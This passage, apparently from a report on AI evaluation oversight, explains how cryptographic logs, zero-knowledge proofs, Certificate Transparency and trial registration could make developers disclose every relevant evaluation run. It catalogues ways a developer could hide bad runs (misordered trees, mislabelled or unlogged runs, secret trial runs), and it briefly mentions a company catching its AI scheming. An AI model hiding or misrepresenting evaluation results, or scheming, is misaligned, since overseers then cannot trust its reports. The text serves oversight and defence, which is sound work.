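The developer sorts the records by score before building the Merkle tree, so the record scoring 41 is leaf 1 and the record scoring 90 is leaf 8. It answers with the records scoring 77, 83 and 90, plus the one scoring 70, the highest score below the cut-off. It also sends the Merkle paths for all four.

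A path reveals a leaf's position, because the regulator has to know at each level whether the supplied hash goes on the left or the right. Here the four records are at leaves 5, 6, 7 and 8, and leaf 8 is the last. Nothing can sit between neighbouring leaves, and every run to the left of leaf 5 scored 70 or less, so no run at 75 or above is missing. A developer who left out the 83 would have to show leaves 5, 6 and 8, and the regulator would ask for leaf 7. If no run had reached 75, the developer would only need to show that the run at the last leaf scored below 75.

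The proof is short. The four records fill the right half of the tree, so the regulator can calculate H5678 from them and needs only H1234 to get the root. In a tree of 2²⁰ records, about a million, one path has 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. Four separate paths would take 2,560 bytes, but neighbouring paths share most of their hashes. The answer to a question like "which runs scored 75 or above?" always extends to the end of the tree, so 20 hashes are enough however many runs the answer contains.

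However, the regulator also learns that one run scored 70, that there were eight runs, and that five fell below the cut-off. The developer could keep the score of 70 secret and prove in zero knowledge that it is under 75, but the positions would still reveal the counts.

### Proving that the tree is sorted

The argument fails if the developer puts the records in the wrong order. Suppose it builds the tree with the scores in the order 41, 48, 83, 55, 62, 70, 77, 90. It can then show the regulator 70, 77 and 90 at leaves 6, 7 and 8. The paths are valid, the leaves are neighbours, and the scores go up, but the 83 at leaf 3 stays hidden.

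*Efficient Consistency Proofs on a Committed Database* (Ostrovsky, Rackoff and Smith, 2003) presents search methods that give consistent answers even if the owner has deliberately corrupted the data. One way is to label each branch of the tree with the lowest and highest scores below it. The regulator follows the search down from the root and rejects any branch whose contents don't fit its label.

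Their method also handles queries with several conditions, such as all runs from March to June that scored 75 or above. For two conditions, the proof's size grows with the square of the logarithm of the database's size. With 256-bit hashes, a proof for three matches among a million records would be about 50 kilobytes, ignoring constant factors.

But a developer can give consistent answers and still hide a record. In the badly ordered tree, the left half contains 41, 48, 83 and 55. If the developer labels it "41 to 55", a search for scores of 75 or above skips that half. No search will return the 83, so every answer fits a database containing only the other seven runs. That satisfies Ostrovsky and colleagues' definition of soundness, which requires all answers to agree with a single valid database. As long as two regulators hold the same root, the developer can't tell one that the 83 exists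 and the other that it doesn't, but it can hide the record from both.

To rule this out, the developer has to prove that the entire list is sorted. *ZKSQL* (Li, Weng and colleagues, 2023), a system for querying private databases, does this in zero knowledge. Its proof shows that the sorted list contains exactly the same records as the original and that each record is no lower than the one before it.

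The first check turns each list into a product. For the scores 83, 41 and 70, the product is (X − 83)(X − 41)(X − 70), which is the same whatever order the scores are in. Suppose the developer's "sorted" list is 41, 70, 70, with the 83 replaced by a second 70. At X = 100, the original list gives 17 · 59 · 30 = 30,090, but the altered one gives 59 · 30 · 30 = 53,100. When X is chosen at random from a huge range, two lists that differ in more than order almost never give the same product.

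The developer needs to prove the order only once for each root. After that, it can answer any number of questions about scores with the short proofs from the eight-run example.

Ostrovsky and colleagues also found a way to hide the positions that Merkle paths reveal. A proof for one record among a million would take about 160 kilobytes, again ignoring constant factors, compared with 640 bytes for an ordinary path. The regulator may still learn an upper limit on the number of records.

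### Zero-knowledge sets

The zero-knowledge sets of Micali and colleagues hide the number of records completely, and they don't require an honest owner. They also extend to simple databases, in which each key has at most one value. The developer can prove either what value a key has or that it has no entry.

For the eight runs, the keys could be whole-number scores from 0 to 100, with each value listing all the runs that got that score. The regulator asks about the 26 scores from 75 to 100. The developer reveals the runs that scored 77, 83 and 90 and proves that the other 23 scores have no entry. The regulator doesn't learn the five lower scores or how many there are.

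The construction uses a tree far too large to build, with a fixed leaf for every possible key. The developer builds only the branches that lead to real entries. At the top of each empty branch, it places a commitment that it can later open to any value. When the regulator asks about a missing key, the developer generates an empty branch and attaches it at that commitment.

A proof that an entry exists has to show that every commitment on the path is of the ordinary, binding kind. The developer can therefore neither claim an entry in a branch it left empty nor deny an entry it stored. In a proof of absence, the two kinds of commitment look identical, so the regulator can't tell how much of the tree is real.

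According to Micali and colleagues, checking a proof takes 2k hashes and 2k modular exponentiations (raising a number to a power and keeping the remainder), where k sets the level of security. With k = 256, checking the proofs for the regulator's 26 questions would take 13,312 of each, which an ordinary computer could easily do.

The developer can still file a run under the wrong key. If it stores the run that scored 83 under the key 41, the regulator will get a valid proof that no run scored 83. Zero-knowledge sets prevent the developer from giving two answers about the same key, but they don't ensure that the developer filed each record under the right key. They also provide no way to list their contents, so the regulator has to know which keys to ask about.

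### Zero-knowledge accumulators

An accumulator represents a whole set by a single short value, and its proofs stay short however large the set is. In *Zero-Knowledge Accumulators and Set Algebra*, Ghosh, Ohrimenko and colleagues added secrecy, so that the value and the proofs reveal nothing about the set beyond the statement being proved. The owner can add and remove members, and outsiders learn only that the set has changed.

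The design turns the set into a polynomial with one factor for each member. The set {77, 83} becomes (77 + z)(83 + z), and the accumulator hides the value of this polynomial at a secret number s. To prove that 77 is in the set, the server divides out the factor (77 + z) and uses the quotient as evidence. Anyone who knows s can fake this evidence, because the polynomial's value at a known point is a number, and the arithmetic in these schemes allows division by any number except zero. An owner who knows s could therefore "prove" that 62 is also in the set.

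Keeping s from the developer would not be enough, because Ghosh and colleagues' definition of soundness also assumes that an honest owner calculates the accumulator's value. A stronger property, undeniability, would stop a dishonest owner from choosing a value for which it can prove both that a record is present and that it is absent. Ghosh and colleagues call this "overkill" when the owner is trustworthy, but a regulator dealing with an AI developer needs it.

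Ghosh and colleagues also note that an accumulator with both secrecy and undeniability is equivalent to a zero-knowledge set. They know of no practical accumulator with fixed-size proofs that uses standard assumptions and works without a trusted set-up. A developer could use their scheme if an independent body kept the log, but that body would have to see the records.

### Asking questions of a hidden database

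A more general method is to prove the result of a database query. Li and colleagues designed ZKSQL for cases where an official body needs statistics from an organisation that can't share its records. One example is the US Department of Education, which collects graduation rates and graduates' earnings from universities. They also mention Columbia University, which fell several places in a 2022 ranking after some of the figures it had submitted turned out to be wrong.

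ZKSQL processes a query one step at a time. To select runs that scored 75 or above, it tests every row and marks rows with lower scores as dummies instead of deleting them. The output has as many rows as the input, so an observer can't tell how many matched. The proof covers the test on every row, so the developer can't skip one without detection.

Li and colleagues tested six standard business queries on a database whose main table had 60,000 rows. Together the queries cost $0.89 in rented computing, or $6.30 with 240,000 rows. The developer and the regulator have to exchange messages throughout, so the proof convinces only the regulator who takes part.

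Gu, Fang and Nawab (2024) removed this limitation in *PoneglyphDB*, whose proofs anyone can check later. Three of the same queries took between 161 and 313 seconds to prove with 60,000 rows. The proofs were 9 to 30 kilobytes, and checking one took less than a second. In *TruthTable* (2026), Namboothiry, Shirzad and colleagues report that proving a query on a million-row database took 55 seconds on average. TruthTable's proofs are short, but short proofs aren't necessarily zero-knowledge, so a developer would need to make sure that these also hide the data.

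An evaluation log would usually be much smaller than these databases. Even for a log of tens of thousands of runs, the developer could prove within minutes that its answer includes every matching record. Proving the model's outputs in a single large evaluation would take far longer.

Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the owner could commit to a fake database and answer every query about it honestly. They propose an auditor, trusted by both sides, who reads the raw data and confirms that the commitment matches it. In an AI evaluation, the auditor would have to see the records but not the model's weights. The auditor would catch records that don't match the commitment or look obviously wrong, but couldn't tell from the database that the developer had left out a run.

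### The statement to prove

For a log of a few thousand records, the developer can skip the search tricks and make one statement about every leaf. The public part is the Merkle root R, the number of leaves N, the disclosed records D and the rule P. The private part is the records r₁ to r_N and the random numbers ρ₁ to ρ_N that went into their commitments. The developer proves in zero knowledge that

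MerkleRoot(Commit(r₁; ρ₁), …, Commit(r_N; ρ_N)) = R

and that, for every i from 1 to N,

rᵢ is in D, or P(rᵢ) is false.

The proof must show that every leaf under R is either disclosed or exempt. The order of the leaves no longer matters because the proof opens all of them. In the badly ordered tree, the 83 at leaf 3 is neither disclosed nor exempt, so the developer can't produce a valid proof.

The regulator should also require a membership proof for each record in D, or the developer could add flattering records that were never in the log.

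A few details can break the statement if the regulator doesn't specify them:

- A leaf might contain nonsense that P can't read. The rule should treat such a leaf as one the developer must disclose, since otherwise a scrambled record would count as exempt.
- Two runs might have identical records, and the developer could disclose one copy to account for both leaves. Each record needs its own serial number, and the proof should check that no two are the same.
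- A full transcript can take up hundreds of megabytes, which is too much to hash inside a proof. Each leaf should therefore hold a short summary with the fields that P uses, plus a hash of the transcript. The developer can then open the transcript later if the regulator picks that run for a spot check.

The proof does not check whether the records are accurate. If the developer logged a score of 83 as 38, the record would fall below the threshold of 75, so the developer could leave it undisclosed and the completeness proof would still pass. To rule this out, the developer would also need to prove the scores of the undisclosed runs, since spot checks could easily miss a single altered score.

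### Who writes the rule

The root fixes the records, but it does not fix the disclosure rule P. If the developer can choose P after seeing the scores, it can set the cut-off at 91, disclose nothing and still prove that its disclosure is complete. Someone else should write P, or at least approve it, before the tests begin.

A computer also has to be able to apply P to the stored fields. A duty to report "serious safety concerns" isn't precise enough for a proof. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Yue Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem by requiring a claim to name the policy and its version, the actions and period the claim covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. For evaluations, P might cover every run of version 3 of a biosecurity test, on any version of a particular model, that took place between January and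 June and scored 75 or above.

The regulator shouldn't be free to change P without limit either. It could work out every score in the log by asking for the number of runs above 40, then above 41, and so on, even though each proof would be zero-knowledge. Gu and colleagues make this point about database queries in general and suggest that the owner filter the questions or add random noise to the answers. A list of permitted questions, agreed in advance, would work better here than noise because the regulator needs exact records.

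### Mislabelled records

P depends on labels, which can be wrong even when nobody is cheating. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) describes a test of an AI agent that writes mathematical proofs. A spending limit and an expired credential each stopped a batch of tasks before the model was called. The software recorded these tasks as failures due to an unfinished proof. The researchers found 16 such records because the records showed no tokens used. When they reran the tasks, all five in one batch succeeded.

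A developer has less reason to look for this kind of error in a test of dangerous capabilities, where it makes the model look safer than it is, than in a mathematics test, where it makes the model look worse. The regulator could require proof that every recorded failure involved a minimum number of tokens, which would have exposed all 16.

Deliberate mislabelling is harder if P covers every run on a listed model version by default and the record contains a hash of that model's weights. The developer then can't exclude a bad run by calling it a debugging exercise. They would have to enter a false hash, which a proof of the model's output could expose.

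Some exemptions will still depend on human judgement, such as whether a test was really broken. An inspector bound to secrecy could read those records. If the developer proves how many records it exempted on such grounds, and there are only a few, the inspector can read all of them instead of a random sample.

### Hiding the number of runs

The statement above reveals N, the number of leaves. To hide the number of runs, the developer can pad the tree with dummy leaves up to a fixed size. Li and colleagues hide the sizes of their intermediate results with dummy rows, though this made two of their six queries more than ten times slower. *VerfGraph* (2026), a system for proving queries on networks of linked records, also marks each row as real or dummy with a private tag.

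These tags would be dangerous in an evaluation log, because a developer could mark a real run as a dummy. The proof should therefore require every dummy leaf to contain the same fixed, empty value. A leaf with a transcript and a score inside then can't pass as padding. With 16 leaves and the eight runs from the example, the proof would cover three groups:

| Hidden contents | What the developer proves | What the regulator learns |
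|---|---|---|
| Five runs that scored 41 to 70 | The scores are below 75 | Nothing about individual runs |
| Three runs that scored 77, 83 and 90 | They match the disclosed records | The full records |
| Eight dummy leaves | They contain the fixed empty value | Nothing about individual leaves |

The regulator can't tell the first group from the third, so it knows only that there were between 3 and 16 runs.

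Padding may give the developer more secrecy than a regulator should accept, because it hides the count. A proven count would let the regulator correct for cherry-picking like that in the Chatbot Arena case. The developer could instead reveal the count to the regulator alone, or prove a limit such as "no more than ten runs". A limit would let the regulator work out how much picking the best result could have helped, without giving competitors the exact number.

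### Corrections and aborted runs

Developers sometimes have good reasons to change a record, for instance when a scoring program has a bug. If they can overwrite the old score, the committed log loses its value. A correction should instead be a new record that contains the hash of the old one, the new score and the reason for the change. Whether P covers the run should depend on the more worrying of the two scores. Otherwise a developer could "correct" a 90 to a 60 and prove that the run is exempt. The regulator also needs to know that later versions of the log still contain the earlier records, which public logs can show.

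Aborted runs are harder to record because the software may crash before it writes anything. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) examines a similar problem in software that decides whether an AI agent may take an action. If the software gives permission and then loses the record, the action goes ahead without evidence. If it writes the record but never delivers the decision, the log may list an action that never happened. Several published systems risk the first failure by letting the agent continue when logging fails. The safer design withholds the decision until the record is in permanent storage.

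An evaluation system could likewise write a start record before it sends the first task to the model, then an end record with the outcome (finished, crashed or stopped by an engineer). If an engineer stops a run after 200 tasks, the start record remains, and P should cover any start record without a matching end record.

Matching start records to end records is a standard database operation called a join, which both ZKSQL and PoneglyphDB can prove. The proof splits the records into matched and unmatched ones and shows that no unmatched start shares a serial number with an unmatched end. If the log has 43 start records and 41 end records, the developer can't present the other two starts as finished runs. However, a start record proves only that the software was about to begin a run, so the developer should keep partial transcripts to show what happened next.

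### The ninth run

Suppose the developer also did a ninth run, which scored 95, on a machine not connected to the logging system. The log still has eight records and the same root. The developer discloses 77, 83 and 90 and proves that every other leaf is exempt. The proof is valid because it covers only the committed log, L, which doesn't include the ninth run.

Better cryptography can't prove that the developer left nothing out. Yue Zhao and colleagues prove this by comparing two possible worlds in which the auditor sees identical records. The developer's claim is true in one world but false in the other, where the developer left an action out of the records. The auditor must reach the same verdict in both, so a sound auditor, which never confirms a false claim, can't confirm the claim in either. Signatures and hash chains don't help, because leaving out a record doesn't change the records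 the developer did sign. Giving outsiders copies of the log's hashes doesn't help either if the hashes cover only what the developer submitted.

Yue Zhao and colleagues also cite an experiment by Dai and colleagues, who introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an AI agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over the log detected none of them, but a second log kept outside the software detected them all.

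A committed log becomes useful if evidence of the ninth run turns up elsewhere. For example, an employee might give the regulator a copy of the transcript with its serial number. The regulator can then ask the developer to prove whether the log contains that number. If the transcript is genuine, a valid proof of absence would confirm that the developer never logged the run. The developer could refuse to answer, but it couldn't add the record without changing the root.

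Without such a lead, the regulator doesn't know there is anything to ask about. To find the ninth run, it needs a record the developer doesn't control, such as a recording of the data centre's network traffic.

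## Certificate Transparency: public logs, receipts and outside checkers

When someone visits a bank's website, the browser checks a certificate, a signed statement that a particular encryption key belongs to the bank's domain. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates. A browser trusts many authorities, and any of them can issue a certificate for almost any site, so one careless or hacked authority can put users of almost any site at risk. In 2011, an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, issued a false certificate for Google, which someone used to spy on Gmail users in Iran. Google had no routine way to find out that the certificate existed.

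A regulator looking for missing evaluation records has a similar problem to a website owner looking for false certificates. Each needs to know about something that another organisation created and may prefer to hide. Google launched Certificate Transparency in 2013 to address this problem for certificates. Certificate authorities enter their certificates in public logs that can only grow, and website owners search the logs for certificates they never asked for. Laurie and colleagues point out that the logs don't prevent an authority from issuing a false certificate, but the affected website owner can discover it.

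### How a certificate gets into a log

The authority first sends a preliminary version of the certificate, called a precertificate, to several logs. Each log's operator returns a signed timestamp, which serves as a receipt, and the authority puts the timestamps into the final certificate. Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires timestamps from two logs if the certificate is valid for up to 180 days, or three if it is valid for longer. At least two different operators must have signed them. Chrome rejects certificates that don't meet these conditions.

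In the original design, the timestamp is only a signed promise to add the certificate within a set period, usually 24 hours. Anyone who holds a timestamp can later demand a membership path from the log. If the operator can't supply one, the timestamp proves that it broke its promise. Website owners, or monitoring firms working for them, download new entries and look for suspicious ones.

### Proving that a log has only grown

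A membership path shows that a record is in the log today, but the operator might delete it tomorrow. A consistency proof shows that a newer version of the log still contains everything in an older one, so no record was deleted between the two. Laurie and colleagues give an example that also applies to evaluation records.

Suppose a developer's log had three records in March and seven in June, and the regulator kept both roots. The March root combines H12 (the hash over records 1 and 2) with H3. The June root combines H1234 with H567. To prove that the log only grew, the developer sends H3, H4, H12 and H567, and the regulator does two calculations:

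1. It combines H12 with H3, which must give the March root.
2. It combines H3 with H4 to get H34, then H12 with H34 to get H1234, then H1234 with H567, which must give the June root.

Both calculations use the same H12 and H3. If the developer changed record 2 in April, the June tree would contain a different H12. Neither the old H12 nor the new one would produce both the March and June roots, so the developer would fail one of the two checks.

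If the March log had contained four records, the proof would need only H567, because the March root would be H1234. A proof for a log of a million records has at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes. The regulator doesn't see any of the records, but it learns how many there were on each date, because it needs the sizes to work out the shapes of the trees.

### Showing different logs to different people

An operator can still cheat by keeping two versions of its log. A developer could show one regulator a log that includes a bad run and another regulator a log that omits it. Each version only grows, so all the consistency proofs pass. Laurie and colleagues do not specify defences against this attack and say that users must therefore treat each log as a trusted third party.

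The deception is hard to keep up, though. Tomescu, Bhupatiraju and colleagues explain in *Transparency Logs via Append-Only Authenticated Dictionaries* that once two copies of the log differ, their roots will never match again. Two regulators can therefore expose the developer by comparing the roots they each hold for the same version of the log.

Millions of browsers can't easily compare roots this way. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes a network of witnesses that does it for them. A witness countersigns a log's latest root only after checking that it is consistent with the last one it signed. The network has 15 purpose-built devices, held by custodians around the world. If users accept only roots signed by 10 of the 15 witnesses, a log operator can show users two conflicting versions of the log only if at least five witnesses sign both. However, a single team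 runs all the devices, so they are less independent than 15 separately run witnesses would be.

Witnesses also don't check the log's contents, so they would countersign a log with false records or one where a run was never recorded.

### Looking up entries

Certificate Transparency provides short proofs that a log has grown, but not that a list of one website's certificates is complete. Entries are stored in order of arrival, so a website owner who wants to be sure of finding every certificate in its name has to download the whole log. Tomescu and colleagues calculated that if 30 million owners did this, the log would have to send out 99.5 gigabytes a second. Most owners leave the job to monitoring firms, which they then have to trust.

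A tree sorted for searching has the opposite problem. Its lookup proofs are short, but new entries can go anywhere in the tree, so it is hard to give a short proof that all the old entries are still there. Tomescu and colleagues' append-only authenticated dictionary provides short proofs of both kinds.

Like the accumulators of Ghosh and colleagues, it represents a set as a polynomial. If the log contains entries 2 and 3, the polynomial is (x − 2)(x − 3). Adding 5 gives (x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 5). The old polynomial divides the new one, and the quotient, x − 5, is the basis of the proof that nothing disappeared. If the operator had dropped 3 while adding 5, the new polynomial would be (x − 2)(x − 5), and the division would leave a remainder.

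To allow proofs that a key is absent, the dictionary also stores every prefix of each binary key. If the only keys are 0101 and 0110, it stores 0, 01, 010 and 011 as well as the full keys. A proof that the prefix 1 is not stored then shows that none of the eight four-digit keys starting with 1 is stored either.

Tomescu and colleagues estimate that their design would reduce the 99.5 gigabytes a second to 0.4. The proof for a lookup that returns 32 values from a million-entry dictionary is 94 kilobytes and takes 2.5 seconds to check. However, adding entries takes more computation, and the set-up uses a secret number that must then be destroyed. IETF's *Key Transparency Architecture* (2026), a draft from the main internet standards body, also adds efficient searches, here for the encryption keys of messaging apps.

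An evaluation log probably doesn't need any of this, because the commitments to 5,000 records take up only 160 kilobytes and the regulator can download them all. An append-only dictionary would be more useful if thousands of outsiders wanted to look up their own runs.

### Certificate Transparency today

In *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, Aas (2025) reports that Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority, now issues more certificates in a day than existed in total in 2013. Its old logs cost nearly a million dollars a year to run. Some important logs, run by various operators, also signed timestamps for certificates but missed the deadline for adding them.

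Let's Encrypt has since replaced its old logs with Static CT logs, which are published as plain files. Feisty Duck reports that the first log of this type costs about $10,000 a year to run. The operator adds the certificate to the log before returning the timestamp, so the receipt is no longer just a promise to add it later. An evaluation log should copy this feature, because a developer with 24 hours to log a run could see how the run went before deciding whether to log it.

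Google also checks that the log operators follow the rules. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes how Google's software tests whether the logs are available, include the certificates they should and remain consistent. Engineers aim to respond to problems within 24 hours.

### Why developers lack the same incentive

Certificate Transparency works because browsers reject unlogged certificates, which forces authorities to log any website certificate that is meant to be used. An AI developer, however, never needs anyone to accept an unfavourable evaluation run, so it can learn what it wants from the run without disclosing it.

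The same problem arose with certificates that weren't meant for browsers. DigiCert, a large certificate authority, used to let customers keep certificates out of the logs, and some did so to keep domain names private (DigiCert, 2026). Browsers showed warnings for these certificates, but that didn't matter if the certificates weren't used in a browser.

Google Chrome closed this gap with a rule for the authorities. Since 15 June 2026, its *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) has required them to log every precertificate before issuing the certificate. An authority that breaks the rule risks losing Chrome's trust, which would make all its certificates useless in that browser. A regulator could likewise penalise a developer for any unlogged run, but it would first have to find out about it.

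Google is also working on certificates that can't exist outside a log. Its *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) describes Merkle Tree Certificates, each of which is a proof of membership in a public tree. Google and Cloudflare are testing them, and Google plans to begin public rollout in early 2027. Under the IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2025), each authority keeps a log of everything it issues, and outsiders countersign it.

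A regulator could similarly refuse to count any evaluation result unless the developer logged the run at its start. The developer would then have to log any run it wanted credit for before knowing the score. If it logged 27 runs and reported only one, the other 26 start records would still be in the log.

But the developer could do trial runs in secret and start a logged run only when it expected a good result. In the earlier example, a model that could complete 20% of dangerous tasks had about a 19% chance of passing a 50-task test by luck. If the developer can choose the tasks and the random seed, it can keep trying in secret until it finds a combination that passes, then repeat that run with logging switched on. If the regulator instead chooses the tasks and seed after the developer has logged the start of the run, the chance of a lucky pass is again about 19%.

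Even with fresh tasks, the developer can still use secret trials to pick its best variant or to train a model for that type of test. Fresh tasks also don't reveal what happened in those trials, such as a successful break-in.

An outsider could require log receipts, as browsers do, if it controlled something the developer needed for the run. For example, the owner of a private set of test questions could release them only after receiving a log receipt. As with fresh audit questions, each set would work only once.

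### Cryptocurrency exchanges and missing debts

Cryptocurrency exchanges have incentives more like those of an AI developer. An exchange holds coins for its customers and is solvent if it has enough to cover what it owes. One that is short of coins can look solvent by leaving out some of its debts. Exchanges do run short, and customers of Mt. Gox, the largest exchange until 2014, lost most of their money.

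In 2013, the Bitcoin developer Greg Maxwell proposed a Merkle tree whose branches carry sums as well as hashes. Suppose an exchange owes Alice 5 coins, Bob 3, Carol 8 and Dan 4. The branch above Alice and Bob carries 8, the branch above Carol and Dan carries 12, and the root carries 20. Alice gets Bob's entry and the Carol–Dan branch, both without names. She checks that 5 + 3 + 12 = 20 and that the hashes lead to the published root.

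If the exchange leaves out Dan, the root total is only 16, but the checks by Alice, Bob and Carol all pass. Only Dan can notice the missing debt, so such systems work only if customers check their own entries (Jump Crypto, 2022).

Maxwell's method also exposes the exchange's total assets and the addresses that hold its coins. According to Princeton CITP's *Provisions*, exchanges gave these privacy risks as a reason for not using it. The Provisions system hides the amounts in Pedersen commitments, which anyone can combine into a commitment to the total without opening them. In the toy version from earlier, with p = 23, g = 2 and h = 3, a commitment to Alice's 5 coins with r = 1 is 4, and a commitment to Bob's 3 coins with r = 2 is 3. Their product, 12, is a commitment to 8 coins with r = 3.

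The exchange then proves in zero knowledge that its hidden assets cover the hidden total. It must also prove that no customer's balance is negative. Otherwise, it could invent a customer with a balance of −10 coins to cancel out real debts.

*Distributed Auditing Proofs of Liabilities*, a later paper by Chalkias and others, extends the method to other totals, including daily COVID-19 cases, unemployment figures and "dislikes". In each case, the publisher may want the total to be low, and the people it counts can check that they are included. An AI developer could use such a scheme to prove how many failed safety tests its log contains, and outside graders could check that the total includes the failures they reported.

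An exchange can also pay customers to keep quiet. If it is short of money, it could record Alice's balance as zero and promise to repay her in full if she doesn't complain. An outside grader who depends on a developer for work could also feel pressure to keep quiet.

### Who could hold receipts for evaluation runs

If an exchange omits m customers, and each of them checks independently with probability p, the chance that at least one notices is

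1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

The spot-check formula from earlier applies here, with customers doing the checking. If 5% of customers check, an exchange that omits ten customers has a 40% chance of being caught, and one that omits 100 has a 99.4% chance. But a developer may need to omit only one run, and then the chance of detection is p. The developer may also know which outsiders never check and omit only their runs. Exchanges can do this too if they can see which customers ask for their proofs.

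Nearly every outsider with a receipt therefore has to check it. Software could do this automatically by requesting a membership path and a consistency proof each time the developer publishes a new root. An omission is also more likely to be caught if more than one outsider holds a receipt for the same run. If a grader checks with 80% probability and a cloud provider independently checks with 50%, the chance that both miss an omission is only 10%.

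Outside testers are well suited to hold receipts because they know which tests they ran. But the developer usually chooses the testers, and their contracts may prevent them from reporting a missing run. Graders can vouch only for the transcripts they received.

Cloud providers know when a customer's chips are busy, but they may not be able to distinguish an evaluation from other work. They also can't help with runs in a developer's own data centre.

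Staff are best placed to know about internal runs. The logging software could automatically send a receipt to the engineer who starts each run, containing just a serial number, a hash and a signature, so it wouldn't reveal any results. But an engineer who wants to hide a run can start it without the logging software. Employees may also fear losing their jobs if they report a missing run, whereas a customer whose balance disappears has a financial reason to complain.

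### Hiding how much the developer runs

Comparable logs for AI seem to be at the prototype stage. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), in *NovaFabric*, describes an experimental system that signs records of AI agents' runs and adds them to an append-only Merkle log. The system detected all three kinds of tampering tested and recorded every expected call to a model or tool, but it captured only about 65% of the types of evidence the test scenarios called for. Anyone who controls the signing key can also sign a false record without detection. The documentation of 11 existing tools for tracing AI agents described no cryptographic protection against changes to stored records.

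If developers published a hash for each run, outsiders could count the runs. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, sjadler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, asked how a company that caught its AI scheming could prove that the evidence was real. One possibility was to publish hashes of the AI's activity almost immediately, but sjadler didn't go as far as recommending this because it might leak other information.

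A commenter replied that the hashes would reveal only how many agents were running, and that the company could hide the number by adding hashes of random strings. It could also publish one commitment to its whole log every 50 milliseconds, whether or not anything had happened. If it later needed to disclose an incident, it could prove in zero knowledge that the record was in the log and that entries had only been added to the log, never changed or removed.

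sjadler agreed that this could probably hide the signal but still had some concerns. The total volume could show how much AI labour a company uses, and a drop at night could show how much the AI depends on human staff. The hashes could also leak something nobody had thought of, or become a valuable target if someone broke the hash function.

Publishing commitments on a fixed schedule hides the volume and the daily pattern, provided the commitments look the same whatever the log contains. An ordinary consistency proof would reveal the log's size, so the developer would need a zero-knowledge version or dummy entries. Pedersen commitments are perfectly hiding, so future code-breaking would not expose their contents, but someone who broke their binding property could open old commitments to false records.

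Publishing a commitment every 50 milliseconds would produce about 1.7 million a day, or 55 megabytes if each is 32 bytes. Evaluations need far fewer. If a run takes an hour, one commitment a minute is enough to fix its start record well before the result is known.

For a regulator, the main drawback is that the commitments look the same whether the developer logged 400 runs that day or none. The developer would have to give the regulator the count privately, with a proof that it matches the log. sjadler also doubted that a matching record would convince people by itself, because a company could have planted a false one in advance. The company might need to announce the logging system beforehand and have a third party verify that it works as claimed.

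## Registering evaluations before they are run

A developer registers an evaluation by describing it to someone outside the company before running it. If the developer doesn't then report a result, the regulator knows which one to ask for.

In the earlier disclosure example, a regulator who thought there was a 50% chance the test had been run had to treat silence like a safety score of 41 out of 100. Once the developer has registered the run, the only innocent explanation for silence is a technical failure. If one registered run in 20 fails this way, the regulator treats silence like a score of 18, so any developer that scored higher does better by publishing.

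### What the journals left out

Medicine has tested registration on a large scale. A company seeking US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approval for a drug must submit the results of all its mid- and late-stage trials, including those it never publishes. Researchers can therefore compare the FDA's full set with the results published in journals. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) makes this comparison for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants.

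| In the journals | Positive trials, according to the FDA | Negative or questionable trials, according to the FDA |
|---|---|---|
| Published, in line with the FDA's view | 37 | 3 |
| Published as if positive | 0 | 11 |
| Not published | 1 | 22 |
| Total | 38 | 36 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) looked positive, but only 51% of all the trials were positive. The published trials made the drugs look 32% more effective overall, and between 11% and 69% more effective for individual drugs. Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether the companies had held trials back or the journals had rejected them.

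Negative trials can come to look positive in print in several ways. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy of treatments* looked at these 74 trials and 31 newer ones, and found articles that omitted unfavourable outcomes or replaced the main outcome with a secondary one. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them* found that 23 of the 74 trials appeared only in articles that combined several trials. Most of those articles didn't examine whether the drug worked better than a placebo. An AI developer could similarly hide a bad run by averaging it with others.

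Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials and seven of the 15 negative ones (47%, up from 11% for the older drugs). Three out of 36 is 8%, not 11%, so the follow-up must have counted the older trials slightly differently. In the meantime, registration requirements had begun in 2005, and a 2007 US law had required companies to report results.

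The sample is too small to prove that registration caused the improvement. But the follow-up marks five trials as unpublished, all negative trials of the drug vilazodone, and lists no public registry number for any of them. Outsiders could identify them only because the FDA had them on file.

### Registered trials with no results

US law requires the organisation behind a clinical trial to register it within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and to report results within 12 months of the trial's main completion date, according to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*. The FDA (2026) found no results for 29.6% of the trials that are past their deadline and very probably covered by the law. Nobody could calculate such a figure for AI evaluations, because there is no list of the evaluations that developers have started.

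The FDA has rarely punished anyone for failing to report trial results. It can impose fines of up to $10,000 a day, according to RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*. But as of July 2026, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page listed eight formal notices since 2021 and no fines. The FDA sent letters to two more companies in October (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026) counts 232 preliminary warnings since 2013. In March 2026, the FDA sent reminders about more than 3,000 trials.

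Pressure from campaigners hasn't achieved much either. After a petition, the FDA agreed to publish its preliminary warnings but refused to commit to fines, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*. UAEM's *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* (2026) describes a campaign targeting 39 organisations with poor records. Their compliance rose by an average of 2.17% in about three months.

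Europe may have done better. *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law* (Bruckner, May 2026) describes a study of 234 drug trials whose results were due. Only 116 had reported on time, 20 had reported late, and 98 had reported nothing of substance. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) then began publishing reporting rates, made email reminders available and helped national regulators identify overdue trials. By November, the EMA put the share of due trials with missing results below 10%, according to *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting* (Bruckner, 2026).

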